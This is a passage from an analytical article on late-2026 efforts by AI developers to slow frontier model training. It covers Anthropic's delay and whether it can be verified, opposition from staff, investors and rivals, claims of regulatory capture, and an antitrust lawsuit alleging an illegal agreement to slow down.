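| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | In force, according to Anthropic | Nothing directly, though evaluators might see it |
| **Publication of perplexity** | Decided by OpenAI | The figures, but not how they compare with rivals' |
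| **Speed limits and capability thresholds** | Proposed | Nothing yet |

Anthropic's delay shows how difficult it is to verify restraint by a single company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. Outsiders also won't see training begin, and Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough to continue.

There is some evidence that the delay is real. In its share-offering prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the prospectus is stronger evidence than an essay. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic postponed something, but notes that the prospectus listed the delay as a commercial risk, while the essay presented it as leadership on safety.

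Anthropic also kept selling new products despite the delay. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models on 9 November. The delay still matters, because the model Anthropic has not yet trained may be the most dangerous, but customers and investors have so far had to give up very little.

### Opposition from staff and investors

Some people inside the companies think pacing is not nearly enough. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Others want developers to stop training more powerful models altogether.

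Amodei opposes stopping AI development for three reasons. He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei would still refuse, fear of rivals is not his main reason.

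Investors push in the other direction. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce revenue. A company with public shareholders may find it harder to accept such losses. Altman gave a similar reason in September for keeping OpenAI private for the rest of the year, saying it had too much safety work to do.

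But investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on 30 November, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Investors may have thought a six-week delay too short to matter, or seen a careful company as a safer investment. They have not yet had to react to a delay that lets a competitor take the lead.

Google is the competitor most likely to test their patience. Hassabis endorsed pacing in September, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases don't contradict his endorsement, because he promised no delay and Google may have been cautious in ways that outsiders cannot see. But they do show that one senior figure's endorsement reveals little about a company's plans.

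### Opposition from rival executives and Sacks

Mark Zuckerberg suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can hold back a dangerous model when it finds one. That works for faults a company can find and fix by itself, but it does not help a company that wants to wait and fears its rivals will not. Zuckerberg later welcomed the White House accord, which left the decision to each company.

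Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected more broadly in 2025, saying he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He took Amodei to mean that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic said Amodei had never claimed. Huang argued that developers make technology safe by working in the open. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but anyone can remove the safeguards from a powerful model once its developer has published it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, because it sells the chips developers use for training.

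David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made the most damaging accusation in 2025, when he said Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a powerful company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. After the September essay, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know they had only wanted favourable rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar charge in November. He argued that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who enforced them.

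The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied that regulatory capture usually takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas AI rules are being debated openly and much of the public distrusts the industry. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that somebody leaked in October. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, which was disputed partly over whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now says that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from claims for damages, though an industry leader seeking only protection would have little reason to want either.

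Whether the rules would shut out small companies depends on which models they cover. If a law covered only the most capable models, a start-up that makes videos with somebody else's model would have no new duties. A start-up trying to build a leading model would have to pay for auditors and evaluators, and keep paying its staff during a 90-day wait, which a rich company could afford more easily. But the wait could also help challengers by holding back the leading company while they caught up.

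As for Sacks's challenge, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported pauses of their own before the end of November. Those pauses are some evidence against his view that the companies only wanted regulation. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators could confirm what each company had stopped and for how long.

### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow AI development and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs see the July staff letter as an early stage of the agreement.

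They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and American law also treats a company's own decision differently from an agreement with rivals. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not stop a company from deciding independently to sell less or to release a product later. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting that the companies agreed. Parallel behaviour is not enough to support a claim, even if competitors are watching each other.

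If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI sees this and decides it can wait too, both are probably within the law. But if they promise each other to wait until January, they have probably made an agreement that restrains trade, even if they sign nothing. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to several film distributors, asking them all to impose restrictions on other cinemas. Each distributor could see that the others had received it, and the Supreme Court treated their acceptance as enough to prove a conspiracy.

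The plaintiffs can present Amodei's essay as a similar invitation and the replies as acceptance. The companies have a good defense because the replies gave no date, speed or measure, and Musk expected research to continue as before. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is more specific, but it concerns inspection and does not reduce what OpenAI sells. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, even though new models kept appearing that autumn.

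A clearer agreement might violate antitrust law even if the developers meant well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument. Courts are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models would carry less legal risk than one on when to train them.

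Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to cooperation. A company can hold back without falling behind if it has a firm assurance that its rivals will do the same, but a plaintiff would use that assurance to prove an agreement. To stay clearly within the law, companies have to keep their pledges separate, which leaves each less sure that the others will hold back.

Amodei foresaw part of this problem in September, when he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start building confidence. Both may be right, because companies can admit evaluators and publish test results without permission but would need legal protection before setting a common limit on training.

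The Justice Department could say that it did not intend to sue over safety talks, but subscribers could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption that also covered private lawsuits, as it did in 2015 for companies sharing information about cyber threats. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has said that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. The White House accord does not create an exemption either, since the president cannot set aside the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary text.

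Congress could also impose the same waiting period or threshold on every developer, so that the companies would not need to promise each other anything. They may ask for such a law together, because the courts generally protect joint appeals to the government. The plaintiffs say they have no objection to this, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to private agreements between profit-making companies.

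The four plaintiffs had only just filed the case when Huamani described it. No court had decided whether there was an agreement or whether the plaintiffs could represent other subscribers, and such cases often take months to reach a first ruling on whether they can proceed. In the meantime, the possibility of damages gives each company's lawyers a reason to oppose any direct promise to a rival, even if their own chief executive and researchers want to make one.
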